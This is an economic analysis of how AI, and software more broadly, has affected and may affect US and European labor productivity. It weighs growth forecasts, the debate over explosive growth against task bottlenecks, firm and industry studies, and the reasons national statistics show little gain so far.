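US labor productivity outside farming and government grew 0.8% a year from 2012 to 2017 and 2.0% a year from 2017 to 2024. Software contributed 1.0 percentage point of the 2.0, and about half of the acceleration. From 2017 to 2024, the software industries made up 6.3% of the business sector and their total factor productivity grew 5.6% a year, so producing software added a little under 0.4 points to annual productivity growth. Software capital earned 6.9% of income and grew by nearly 10% a year relative to labor, so using software added almost 0.7 points. The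 shorter version that Bontadini and colleagues published in 2026 reports the same overall contribution.

But the software total includes much besides AI, such as payroll systems, phone apps and the video calls offices relied on during the pandemic, and most of the period came before ChatGPT. Bontadini and colleagues accept that further research is needed to establish whether AI caused the acceleration. In *Monetary Policy During Technological Transformation*, Faria-e-Castro and Ozkan (2026) also find that US TFP growth has stayed close to its historical average since AI investment surged in late 2022. The contribution of 1.0 point is therefore better read as an upper limit on what AI added through software than as an estimate.

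For the future, Bontadini and colleagues use a formula that amounts to

extra growth in labor productivity = s × d + (s × d ÷ labor's share of income)

where s is the innovation sector's share of the economy and d is the amount by which AI speeds up that sector's TFP growth relative to the rest. The first term is the production effect and the second is the use effect. With a labor share of 60%, their central estimates are

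United States: 0.15 × 2.5 + (0.15 × 2.5 ÷ 0.6) = 1.0 percentage point a year

Europe: 0.10 × 1 + (0.10 × 1 ÷ 0.6) = about 0.3 percentage points a year

American businesses invest about 18% of their output in knowledge of all kinds, and European businesses invest about 14%. Bontadini and colleagues round both shares down because AI could make this knowledge cheaper to produce. The 2.5 figure comes from the software industries, whose lead in TFP growth over the whole business sector widened from 2.1 points in 2012–2017 to 4.7 points in 2017–2024. The figure for Europe is lower because its software industries have been less productive.

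The 2.5 figure is the weakest part of the forecast. It rests on the assumptions that AI caused the entire acceleration in software, that the acceleration extends to fields such as advertising and design, and that it never fades. If AI caused only half of the acceleration, the US forecast would fall to 0.5 points a year. If, in addition, AI affected only software, which is about 5% of the economy, the forecast would fall to 0.17 points.

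Even an extra 0.17 points of growth a year would raise labor productivity by 3.8% in about 22 years, and an extra point a year would do so in less than four. So how long the extra growth lasts matters more than its exact size. Filippucci and colleagues give a maximum of 0.9 points of TFP growth, which converts to more than one point of labor productivity growth, but their forecast covers only a decade. The forecast by Bontadini and colleagues has no end date, and their model doesn't show how long the economy would take to reach the higher growth rate.

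There is good reason to expect AI to matter sooner than steam did. A new industry adds little to national productivity while it is tiny, however fast it improves. Steam added only about 0.01 percentage points a year to labor productivity growth between 1760 and 1800, and steam engine production took about a century to reach 4% of GDP. Software production has already reached that share in some economies.

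### Whether generative AI is a method of invention

Bontadini and colleagues follow earlier research in classifying deep learning, the technique behind modern AI, as both a general-purpose technology and a method of inventing. Steam power and electricity were general-purpose technologies, but they did not make research itself much more productive. The economist Zvi Griliches called hybrid corn a method of inventing because breeders could use it to develop better corn for each region, but it was no use outside farming.

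Baily and colleagues ask whether the same is true of generative AI. Its adoption is growing but uneven. Half of American workers had used AI at work by late 2025, but only 13% used it daily. Generative AI has also led to further inventions, such as coding assistants, tools that connect AI to robots, and agents that handle medical paperwork. The technology keeps improving. The cost of training a model of a given size halved about every eight months through 2024, and the price of computing power on graphics chips fell by an average of 24% a year from 2007 to 2024.

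They also describe several ways generative AI could make research more productive. It can fill gaps in telescope images, analyze large collections of text, and draft grant applications. Engineers can test designs on "digital twins", computer simulations of real objects, before building anything. Scientists' share of the use of Anthropic's Claude is much larger than their share of employment. Since 2023, about 60 public companies a quarter have mentioned AI on investor calls in connection with research.

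These figures show that researchers use AI, but not how many more discoveries they make with it. Baily and colleagues call their evidence "suggestive", which is about right. They point out that nobody yet knows whether AI saves time on research writing once people have checked and edited its drafts. They also cite a jump of about 50% in US AI patents, but it had happened by 2019, so ChatGPT can't have caused it.

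They cite the long delay with computers as one reason for caution. Engineers had developed the transistor and the basics of computer design by the end of the 1940s, but productivity didn't surge until about fifty years later. Older kinds of AI may also be adding less to growth than they once did. If so, generative AI has to make up for that decline before productivity growth can rise above its recent rate. Growth might then not visibly accelerate, even with a gain of 3.8% over what the economy would have produced without AI.

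### Research that feeds on itself

Growth could be much faster if AI does the research, because better AI then means more research effort. The idea equation can describe this if A stands for the quality of AI software. With human researchers, R depends on how many people work on AI. If AI does all the work on a fixed number of computers, R rises in proportion to A, and A's growth rate becomes a constant times A^φ. The table assumes that the first doubling of software quality takes 12 months.

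| φ | Months needed for each of the first four doublings | Long-run result |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 12, 17, 24, 34 | Progress slows |
| 0 | 12, 12, 12, 12 | Steady exponential growth |
| 0.5 | 12, 8.5, 6, 4.2 | Infinite after 41 months |
| 1 | 12, 6, 3, 1.5 | Infinite after 24 months |

Economists call the infinite result a singularity. Since nothing real becomes infinite, the term means that progress accelerates until something outside the model stops it. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) suggests two possible limits, the computing power that researchers need for experiments and the data they need for training. The paper also notes that better computer chips have long created a similar feedback loop by helping engineers design the next generation of chips.

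Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, add links to the rest of the economy. Better software can speed up research in other sectors, and progress there can speed up software research. Higher output also pays for more research. In their model, growth becomes explosive if these loops together outweigh the increasing difficulty of finding ideas. A negative φ in software would therefore not rule out explosive growth. In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, they assume that AI takes over all software research and 5% of the work in other sectors, and the model reaches a singularity within six years.

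*Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) reviews a more general argument. Twice as many workers and machines can produce twice as much with the same ideas, but if some of them do research, ideas improve too, and output more than doubles. Unlike the human population, the number of AI workers could grow with output, because companies can spend their profits on more of them. Each round of investment would then bring a larger percentage gain than the last. This follows from standard growth models rather than special assumptions about AI, so economists can't easily dismiss it, but it does require AI that can replace people in nearly all kinds of work.

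Automating production may matter at least as much for growth as automating research. In a review of growth models, Trammell and Korinek find that growth would rise dramatically if machines could do all the work of production, including building more machines. Automating research would speed up this change but might not cause it alone. *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024) likewise finds that enough automation of ordinary production always leads to explosive growth in its model.

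### The bottleneck argument

The main reply is that output depends on the tasks that are hardest to automate. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, call these tasks "weak links" and combine tasks in a formula whose basic form is

Y = (Σ Y_i^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

where Y is total output, Y_i is the amount of task i, and σ measures how easily one task can substitute for another. They set σ below 1, which makes every task essential. If σ is 0.5, for example, the formula becomes

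Y = 1 ÷ (1/Y_1 + 1/Y_2 + …)

Suppose a research project consists of ten tasks, people do an equal amount of each, and the project's output is 1. If AI can do one of the tasks in unlimited amounts, output rises to only 1.11. With five such tasks it rises to 2, and with nine to 10. The researchers could raise output further by moving to the remaining tasks, but it would still be limited until AI could do all ten. Charles Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, gives the example of inverting a matrix, which computers do almost instantly, although a person still has to decide which matrix to invert. Growth speeds up only after automation has removed the vast majority of these bottlenecks.

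Jones and Tonetti base their forecast on past automation in the United States. They estimate that if machines had taken over no further tasks after 1950, total factor productivity in private business would have grown 87% less between 1950 and 2023. Replacing a worker with a machine brings almost no gain at first, because firms switch when the two cost about the same. The gain comes afterward, because machines improve at least three percentage points a year faster than people.

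In Jones and Tonetti's model, automation leads to more ideas, which lead to more automation. If AI continues the historical pattern, growth still rises to only 2.5% a year by 2075. If AI makes the whole economy automate as fast as the computer industry has, income becomes infinite, but not until around 2060. These numbers are preliminary. They also depend on what Jones and Tonetti call a "heroic measurement", in which they asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool which tasks machines had taken over in each period.

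Even the slow scenario could add more than the IMF paper's 3.8%. If growth rose steadily from 2% to 2.5% over 50 years, output would end up about 13% higher than if growth had stayed at 2%. Other kinds of automation would account for some of that gain, but AI would need to contribute only about 30% of it to reach 3.8%.

Davidson and colleagues respond that bottlenecks don't prevent explosive growth if AI takes over new tasks fast enough. The two sides disagree more about how long bottlenecks will last than about how they work. Jones and Tonetti judge this from history, which is reasonable unless AI is very different from earlier machines, as Davidson and colleagues think it may be. For the next ten years, the bottleneck argument seems stronger outside software, because laboratories, factories and clinical trials require physical work, but it is much weaker as a forecast for 50 years.

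Bottlenecks also differ between fields. Benjamin Jones (2025) argues that AI's effect on a field of research depends on the share of tasks AI performs, how productive it is at them, and how strong the bottlenecks are. Software design could therefore speed up greatly, while cancer research, which has to wait for patients to respond to treatment, could gain much less.

*Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) models inventions as combinations of existing ideas and finds that AI could even slow the growth of knowledge. In the model, AI makes ideas easier to combine and attracts more research, but the ideas that researchers combine become more alike. Beyond a certain level of automation, this loss of variety outweighs the gains. The result comes from a simulation with assumed equations, so it shows a possible risk, not a likely outcome.

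### AI in research so far

Davidson and colleagues point out that AI companies increasingly use AI to speed up their own AI research. The first part of the feedback loop therefore already exists, but that doesn't show how strong the loop is. Progress would keep accelerating only if each improvement in AI sped up research by more than enough to offset the added difficulty of finding the next one.

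The direct effect on national productivity is small, because AI research is a small industry. If it made up 0.5% of GDP, for example, and AI halved its costs, the saving would be only 0.25% of GDP. A larger effect would have to come from other businesses using the better models.

AI also does more of the work in some kinds of research than in others. In the 2025 data on Claude that Baily and colleagues use, programmers ask the AI to complete a task, rather than help with it, in more than half of their requests. Economists do so in about 23% of theirs. These are shares of requests, not of all the work, so a programmer could hand over every small task and still spend most of the day deciding what to build.

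A discovery raises productivity only when someone uses it to make something better or cheaper. Jones and Tonetti cite AlphaFold, an AI model that predicts the shapes of proteins, as an example of AI that already automates part of research. A drug company can use such a prediction to choose what to test, but it still has to make the drug and try it on patients, which takes years. Any effect on output per worker would therefore come long after the research became faster.

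## What productivity data since 2017 show

Far more businesses use AI now than in 2017, so newer data can show whether its effect on productivity has grown. Several studies of companies and industries suggest that it has, but the evidence in national statistics is much weaker. US productivity has grown faster since late 2022 than it did in the 2010s, but economists can trace little of the improvement to AI.

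### Companies that hired AI workers

Babina, He and Jiang (2026), in *Canaries in the Gold Mine*, measure a company's investment in AI by the workers it employs with AI skills, from older machine learning to today's AI agents. Unlike a patent count, this measure includes companies that adapt AI for their own use without patenting it, but it misses companies whose staff only use a chatbot built by someone else.

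Companies that invested more in AI had faster productivity growth from 2018 to 2024, according to Long (2026) in *Fact of the Week*. A one-standard-deviation larger rise in a company's share of AI workers was associated with 6.2 percentage points more growth in sales per worker over the six years, and 7.5 points more growth in total factor productivity (TFP). For example, if two companies one standard deviation apart both start with sales of $300,000 per worker, and the one that invests less in AI grows by 12% to $336,000, the other would reach about $355,000.

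Buying more equipment can't explain the gain in TFP, and Long reports that acquisitions, offshoring, the pandemic and earlier productivity trends don't explain the results either. The offshoring check matters because a company that pays a foreign supplier to do half its work has higher sales per worker without being more efficient.

Babina and colleagues attribute the gains to organization capital, the knowledge and ways of working that a company builds up through experience. For example, an engineer at an insurer might study how the best staff judge difficult claims and build their methods into the claims system, so the company keeps those methods after the staff leave. By the paper's measure, 58% of AI jobs build organization capital, compared with 31% of other jobs. According to a University of Maryland page on Babina's work, the gains were especially strong at companies that began with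 less organization capital, which is some evidence against the idea that only well-organized companies benefit.

The main weakness is that companies choose whether to hire AI workers. A new chief executive might hire AI engineers in 2018 and also close the company's worst stores. Sales per worker would rise for both reasons, and checking the company's earlier record would not reveal the problem. AI itself therefore probably contributed less than the 6.2 points.

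Babina and colleagues find no link between AI investment and productivity growth over the previous decade. This is hard to reconcile with the IMF working paper's estimate of a 0.8 to 1.2% gain by 2017. Both results could be right if the early gains went to businesses that bought their AI, such as a brewery that installed an AI system to inspect bottles but employed no AI engineers. Still, if the companies that invested most in AI had no measurable gain, the patent estimate is more likely to include some of the effect of ordinary computing.

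### Industries and states exposed to AI

To avoid bias from companies choosing whether to adopt AI, Johnston and Makridis compare industries and states by how exposed their work is to AI. Their administrative data cover nearly all US employers. They use a difference-in-differences design, which compares the change in one group with the change in another. For example, if output grew by 20% in more exposed workplaces and 13% in less exposed ones, the estimated effect would be seven percentage points, assuming both groups would otherwise have grown equally.

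The complete coverage is an advantage because if an insurer in Ohio uses AI to win customers from another Ohio insurer, the gain and the loss cancel out in the state's total. In a study of individual companies, the gain could look like higher productivity. Customers won from another state can still distort the result.

Johnston and Makridis also control for anything that affects a whole state, or a whole industry nationwide, in a given year. So a boom in Texas or a good year for insurers everywhere can't explain the 7% rise in output associated with each standard deviation of exposure.

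The 7% is a rise in total output, though, and employment also rose, by 4% per standard deviation of exposure, in workplaces where AI is likely to need human collaboration. If output in those workplaces rose by 7%, output per worker rose by only about 2.9%. Where AI can do tasks on its own, exposure had no significant effect on employment. According to ProMarket's summary of the research, wages rose, but most of the additional revenue went to the owners of capital as profit.

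The main reason for doubt is that the effect began in 2021, just as the economy was recovering from the pandemic. Many of the jobs most exposed to AI are office jobs that people can do from home, so an industry might have done better in states where more of its staff could work remotely, even if nobody there used AI. A 7% effect is also surprisingly large for a period when few companies used AI.

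*Early Estimates of the Impact of AI Within BEA's Industry Economic Accounts* (Highfill and Samuels, 2026) presents a similar analysis using the industry data behind US GDP. Its baseline model links AI to higher productivity and lower use of inputs, but the productivity result weakens under different assumptions about timing. This is a serious limitation because nobody knows how long AI takes to affect output.

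### US productivity growth

US output per hour in nonfarm businesses grew 2.1% over the year to the third quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. In the third quarter alone, it grew at an annual rate of 3.6%, according to Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026). Growth in the other three quarters must therefore have averaged about 1.6%, close to the 1.5% or so that Syverson gives for the 2010s, which makes the third-quarter rate alone a poor guide to the trend.

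Growth over several years is more informative. Quarterly industry data from the Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City show that labor productivity grew about 2.5% a year from the third quarter of 2022 to the second quarter of 2025, up from 1.2% in 2010–2019. Over those eleven quarters, the faster growth raised output per hour about 3.6% more than growth at the earlier rate would have. That is nearly the IMF paper's long-run upper limit of 3.8% in less than three years, which would be remarkable if AI had caused it.

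The distribution of productivity growth across industries suggests that AI was not the main cause. Industries that produce about 64% of the economy's value added made no net contribution, because declines in some canceled out gains in others. Retail, information, professional services and real estate contributed the most, but they had also led in the 2010s. Manufacturing's contribution increased more than the information sector's, although manufacturers reported using AI less.

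Industries with more AI did grow faster. In the Kansas City Fed's data for late 2023 to mid-2025, the relationship was roughly

yearly productivity growth = 0.8% + 0.2 × percentage of firms using AI

An industry where 10% of firms used AI would have grown 2.8% a year, two points more than an industry where none did. But if AI caused all of that difference, 10% adoption would explain more than the whole 1.3-point acceleration since the 2010s. An effect that large is hard to believe, especially since many firms that use AI use it very little.

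A better explanation is that industries such as software were already growing faster before they adopted generative AI. In a Federal Reserve Board note, *The AI Buildout and the Economy*, Soto, Thieu and Allen (2026) find higher productivity growth in sectors with more AI exposure, but the trends in sectors with high, medium and low exposure have been fairly consistent over time. The Kansas City Fed also found that AI adoption accounted for less than 3% of the variation in how much industries' contributions to national growth had changed since the 2010s.

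Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) reach a similar conclusion in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve Board staff paper published in November. They judge that AI has had only a small effect on aggregate productivity growth so far, and that the recent pickup probably has causes that predate the spread of generative AI. They nevertheless expect large and lasting effects, because AI appears to be a general-purpose technology. Most of their analysis dates from June, so it does not include the strong third quarter.

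Faria-e-Castro and Ozkan found near-average TFP growth, which also gives little sign of a large effect. Bontadini and colleagues measured the contribution of all kinds of software.

Some estimates based on surveys are more optimistic. Researchers at the St. Louis Fed asked workers how many hours generative AI saved them and calculated that it may have raised labor productivity by as much as 1.3% in the three years after ChatGPT's release, according to the Gulf Times' *The Fed is fixated on AI*. That would be about a third of the extra growth in the Kansas City Fed's data, and slightly more than the IMF paper attributes to AI over 17 years. But the calculation assumes that workers know how much time they save and that they use that time to produce more.

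Companies are also more enthusiastic about AI's effect on productivity than the national data support. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Goldman finds ‘no meaningful relationship between AI and productivity’*, reports that Goldman Sachs found gains of about 30% in two uses of AI but no meaningful link between AI and productivity across the economy. The St. Louis Fed's *AI and Productivity* (2026) finds that companies increasingly mention AI when they discuss productivity with investors. The analysis covered 490,000 earnings calls, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Fed study*, but even with a sample that large, it mostly measures what executives want investors to hear.

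### The IMF's view of gains so far

In its 2026 forecasts, the IMF treats AI mainly as a source of demand. The *World Economic Outlook Update, July 2026* projected global growth of 3.0% in 2026 and 3.4% in 2027, and described an uneven outlook shaped by war and AI. In October the IMF raised its 2026 global forecast to 3.1% and projected US growth of 2.3% in both 2026 and 2027. IMF economists said the AI boom was offsetting the damage from expensive oil and gas (Kurtenbach, 2026, *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year*).

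The United States and China account for more than three quarters of net demand for imported AI equipment, according to the same IMF report. Its forecasts also assume that the demand boom will moderate. Growth from this demand is not evidence that businesses using AI have become more productive.

On the day of the October forecasts, IMF chief economist Silvana Tenreyro said that productivity gains from AI were not yet visible, according to East Money's *IMF chief economist: productivity gains from AI not yet seen* (2026), a one-line news flash in Chinese. A month earlier, the Fund had published a working paper that found such gains in data ending in 2017. Both could be right, because Tenreyro was probably talking about the recent surge in AI, and a gain of around 1% spread over 17 years might not show up in national statistics. Her remark is a stronger challenge to forecasts in which AI adds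 a percentage point a year to growth, because several years of gains that size should be noticeable.

### Why company gains may not reach national totals

The simplest explanation is that most businesses still use little AI. The US Census Bureau asks firms every two weeks whether they have used it in the last two weeks. Soto and colleagues report that the share is rising and that larger firms are generally more likely to report using it. The survey question doesn't measure how much firms use AI, so an accountant who asked a chatbot one question counts the same as a bank that rebuilt its fraud department around AI.

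Surveys of executives show higher adoption. *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than half of the firms in a survey of nearly 750 executives had invested in AI. This is consistent with Carollo and colleagues' finding that most firms use AI lightly or not at all, since a firm can invest in a technology long before it becomes part of everyday work. In a later summary, *AI, Productivity, and Work* (2026), Baslandze and colleagues describe adoption as widespread but shallow.

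Shallow use limits the national gain as much as a small number of users does. Suppose companies that use AI produce 30% of the economy's output, apply it to a tenth of their work and cut the cost of that work by 25%. The gain to the economy is

0.30 × 0.10 × 0.25 = 0.75%

If those companies applied AI to half of their work with the same saving, the gain would be 3.75%, close to the IMF paper's upper limit, even if no other company used AI. Soto and colleagues point out that bottlenecks can reduce the gain further. A programmer who writes code 10% faster doesn't release software sooner if every new version has to wait for the same security review.

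Some of the gains at individual companies come at the expense of their rivals. Suppose two furniture stores each have 100 workers and sales of $20 million, and one uses AI advertising to take $1 million in sales from the other. A study comparing the stores would find a gap of more than 10% in sales per worker, even though their combined sales haven't changed. Baslandze and colleagues find that AI's gains seem to come mainly from innovation and higher demand, and less from cost cutting. Better products can benefit the whole economy, but part of the extra demand could easily come from competitors.

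Selection can also exaggerate AI's effect if well-run companies adopt it earlier. National statistics cover all companies, so the total doesn't rise just because the well-run ones adopt it first.

Sales per worker can also overstate what a company contributes. According to a version of the survey paper by Baslandze, McClure and colleagues, the typical firm has added little capital per worker and mostly rents its AI. If a company pays an AI supplier $5,000 per worker and its sales rise by $6,000 per worker, it has added only $1,000 of value per worker. The other $5,000 is the supplier's revenue, which isn't part of the output of the company's country if the supplier is foreign.

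### Reorganization and the J-curve

Imas suggests that the economy may now be on the falling part of the productivity J-curve, a pattern the economists Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson described. For example, a company with 100 workers who each produce $100,000 a year might assign some of them to redesign its work around AI.

| Year | Workers producing output | Output per producing worker | Output divided by all 100 workers |
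|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 100 | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| 1 | 90 | $100,000 | $90,000 |
| 2 | 95 | $104,000 | $98,800 |
| 3 and later | 100 | $108,000 | $108,000 |

Suppose a company's productivity drops by 10% in the first year after it adopts AI and is 8% higher by the third. The early losses outweigh the gains until the fourth year. If companies with a fifth of the economy's workers are in their first year and companies with another fifth are in their third, national productivity is 0.4% lower than it would have been without AI, even though all of these companies will end up more productive.

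Part of the drop is a measurement error. The ten workers who spend the first year on the redesign create something valuable, and if statisticians counted it as an investment worth $1 million, output wouldn't fall. But companies can also suffer real losses. *The Rise of Industrial AI in America* (McElheran, Yang and colleagues, 2025) used detailed Census Bureau data on American manufacturers for 2017 and 2021 and found significant productivity losses before medium-term gains. During the adjustment, unfinished goods piled up, and companies bought robots and cut jobs.

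Early adopters in manufacturing that got through the initial losses later grew faster on average. If some companies abandon AI or go out of business, the average gain among the rest is higher than a new adopter should expect.

The J-curve could plausibly explain why gains arrive late, but economists can too easily use it to explain away any disappointing number. US productivity growth has risen since 2022, so there is no obvious national dip. AI could still be holding productivity down while something else raises it, but to show this across the economy, economists would need direct evidence of losses from reorganization, like those McElheran and colleagues found in factories.

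### Output that statistics miss

Highfill and Samuels note that the US national accounts have no entry for AI, so statisticians can't look up its contribution. When a hospital uses AI to schedule its operating rooms, the benefit appears as more health care, and the AI supplier's revenue appears in a different industry.

Falling prices can also distort measured output. Soto and colleagues explain that statisticians often infer the output of services from revenue, so they need to know how prices have changed. Suppose AI lets a translation agency halve its prices, and the agency still translates a million pages a year. Its revenue halves, and if the official price index doesn't capture the price cut, its measured output halves too.

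Economists may also credit the wrong source of growth. A company's AI servers are counted as capital, but the work of learning to use them may not be recorded. If that work later makes the company more productive, its TFP seems to rise without explanation. This kind of mismeasurement could hide a real gain for years, but probably not a very large one in every industry, including those such as manufacturing where output is easier to count.

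### Telling the explanations apart

These explanations lead to different predictions, so better data could show which of them matter most.

| Explanation | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| Few companies use AI much | The gain per use stays about the same, and national productivity rises as companies use AI for more of their work |
| Companies take sales from rivals | Competitors without AI lose about as much as AI users gain, and the industry's total barely changes |
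| Better companies choose AI | Companies that get AI by chance gain much less than companies that choose it |
| Reorganization takes time | Adopters spend heavily on training and redesign, and their productivity falls before it rises |
| Statistics miss output | Physical counts, such as claims settled or pages translated, rise faster than official output |

A company with many offices could provide good evidence by introducing AI in a random half of them first. Any difference between the two groups would then be due to AI or chance, not selection. The offices with AI might still gain sales by taking them from rivals, so researchers would also have to follow competitors in the same towns.

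Soto and colleagues suggest watching whether productivity growth in sectors highly exposed to AI pulls further ahead of growth in less exposed ones, and whether productivity rises along with AI investment. A widening gap between the sectors would be stronger evidence of an effect from AI than the current gap, which existed before generative AI, but it could still have other causes.

The basic problem is a lack of detailed, reliable data on what companies do with AI, which McElheran pointed out to the Gulf Times. Babina (2026), in *Understanding Firms' AI Efforts and Their Economic Impact*, adds that existing datasets can lead to different conclusions because they measure different things, such as inventing AI, using it or building it in-house instead of buying it. A patent study of 2000–2017 and a study of AI hiring in 2018–2024 differ in both the period they cover and how they define AI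 activity, and either difference could explain the larger effect in the newer study.

### Whether national data could show a 1% gain

The IMF paper's historical estimate amounts to only about 0.06 percentage points a year, which would be almost impossible to see in national data. Suppose productivity growth normally varies by one percentage point from year to year, and economists somehow know exactly what its average would have been without AI. To distinguish AI's effect from chance at the usual standard of two standard errors, they would need

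years of data = (2 × yearly variation ÷ yearly effect)²

or about 1,200 years for the historical estimate. The table applies the same formula to larger effects.

| Gain in labor productivity | Percentage points a year | Years of data needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1% over 17 years | 0.06 | 1,200 |
| 3.8% over 30 years | 0.12 | 260 |
| 3.8% over 20 years | 0.19 | 115 |
| 3.8% over 10 years | 0.37 | 29 |
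| 1.3% over 3 years | 0.43 | 22 |
| 1 point a year, with no end date | 1.00 | 4 |

Even if AI raised labor productivity by the full 3.8% within ten years, growth would return to its old rate long before economists had the 29 years of data they needed. They would need even more data than that, because they have to estimate what growth would have been without AI, which a recession or an oil shock can change.

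The absence of a clear AI effect in national data is no evidence against the paper's historical estimate, and only weak evidence against a 3.8% gain that arrives slowly. The data are more useful for testing the largest forecasts, because an AI contribution of a full percentage point a year since late 2022 should be starting to show by now. Productivity growth since then has been about a percentage point faster than in the 2010s, so the timing of the pickup and its weak link to AI adoption are important for judging whether AI caused it.
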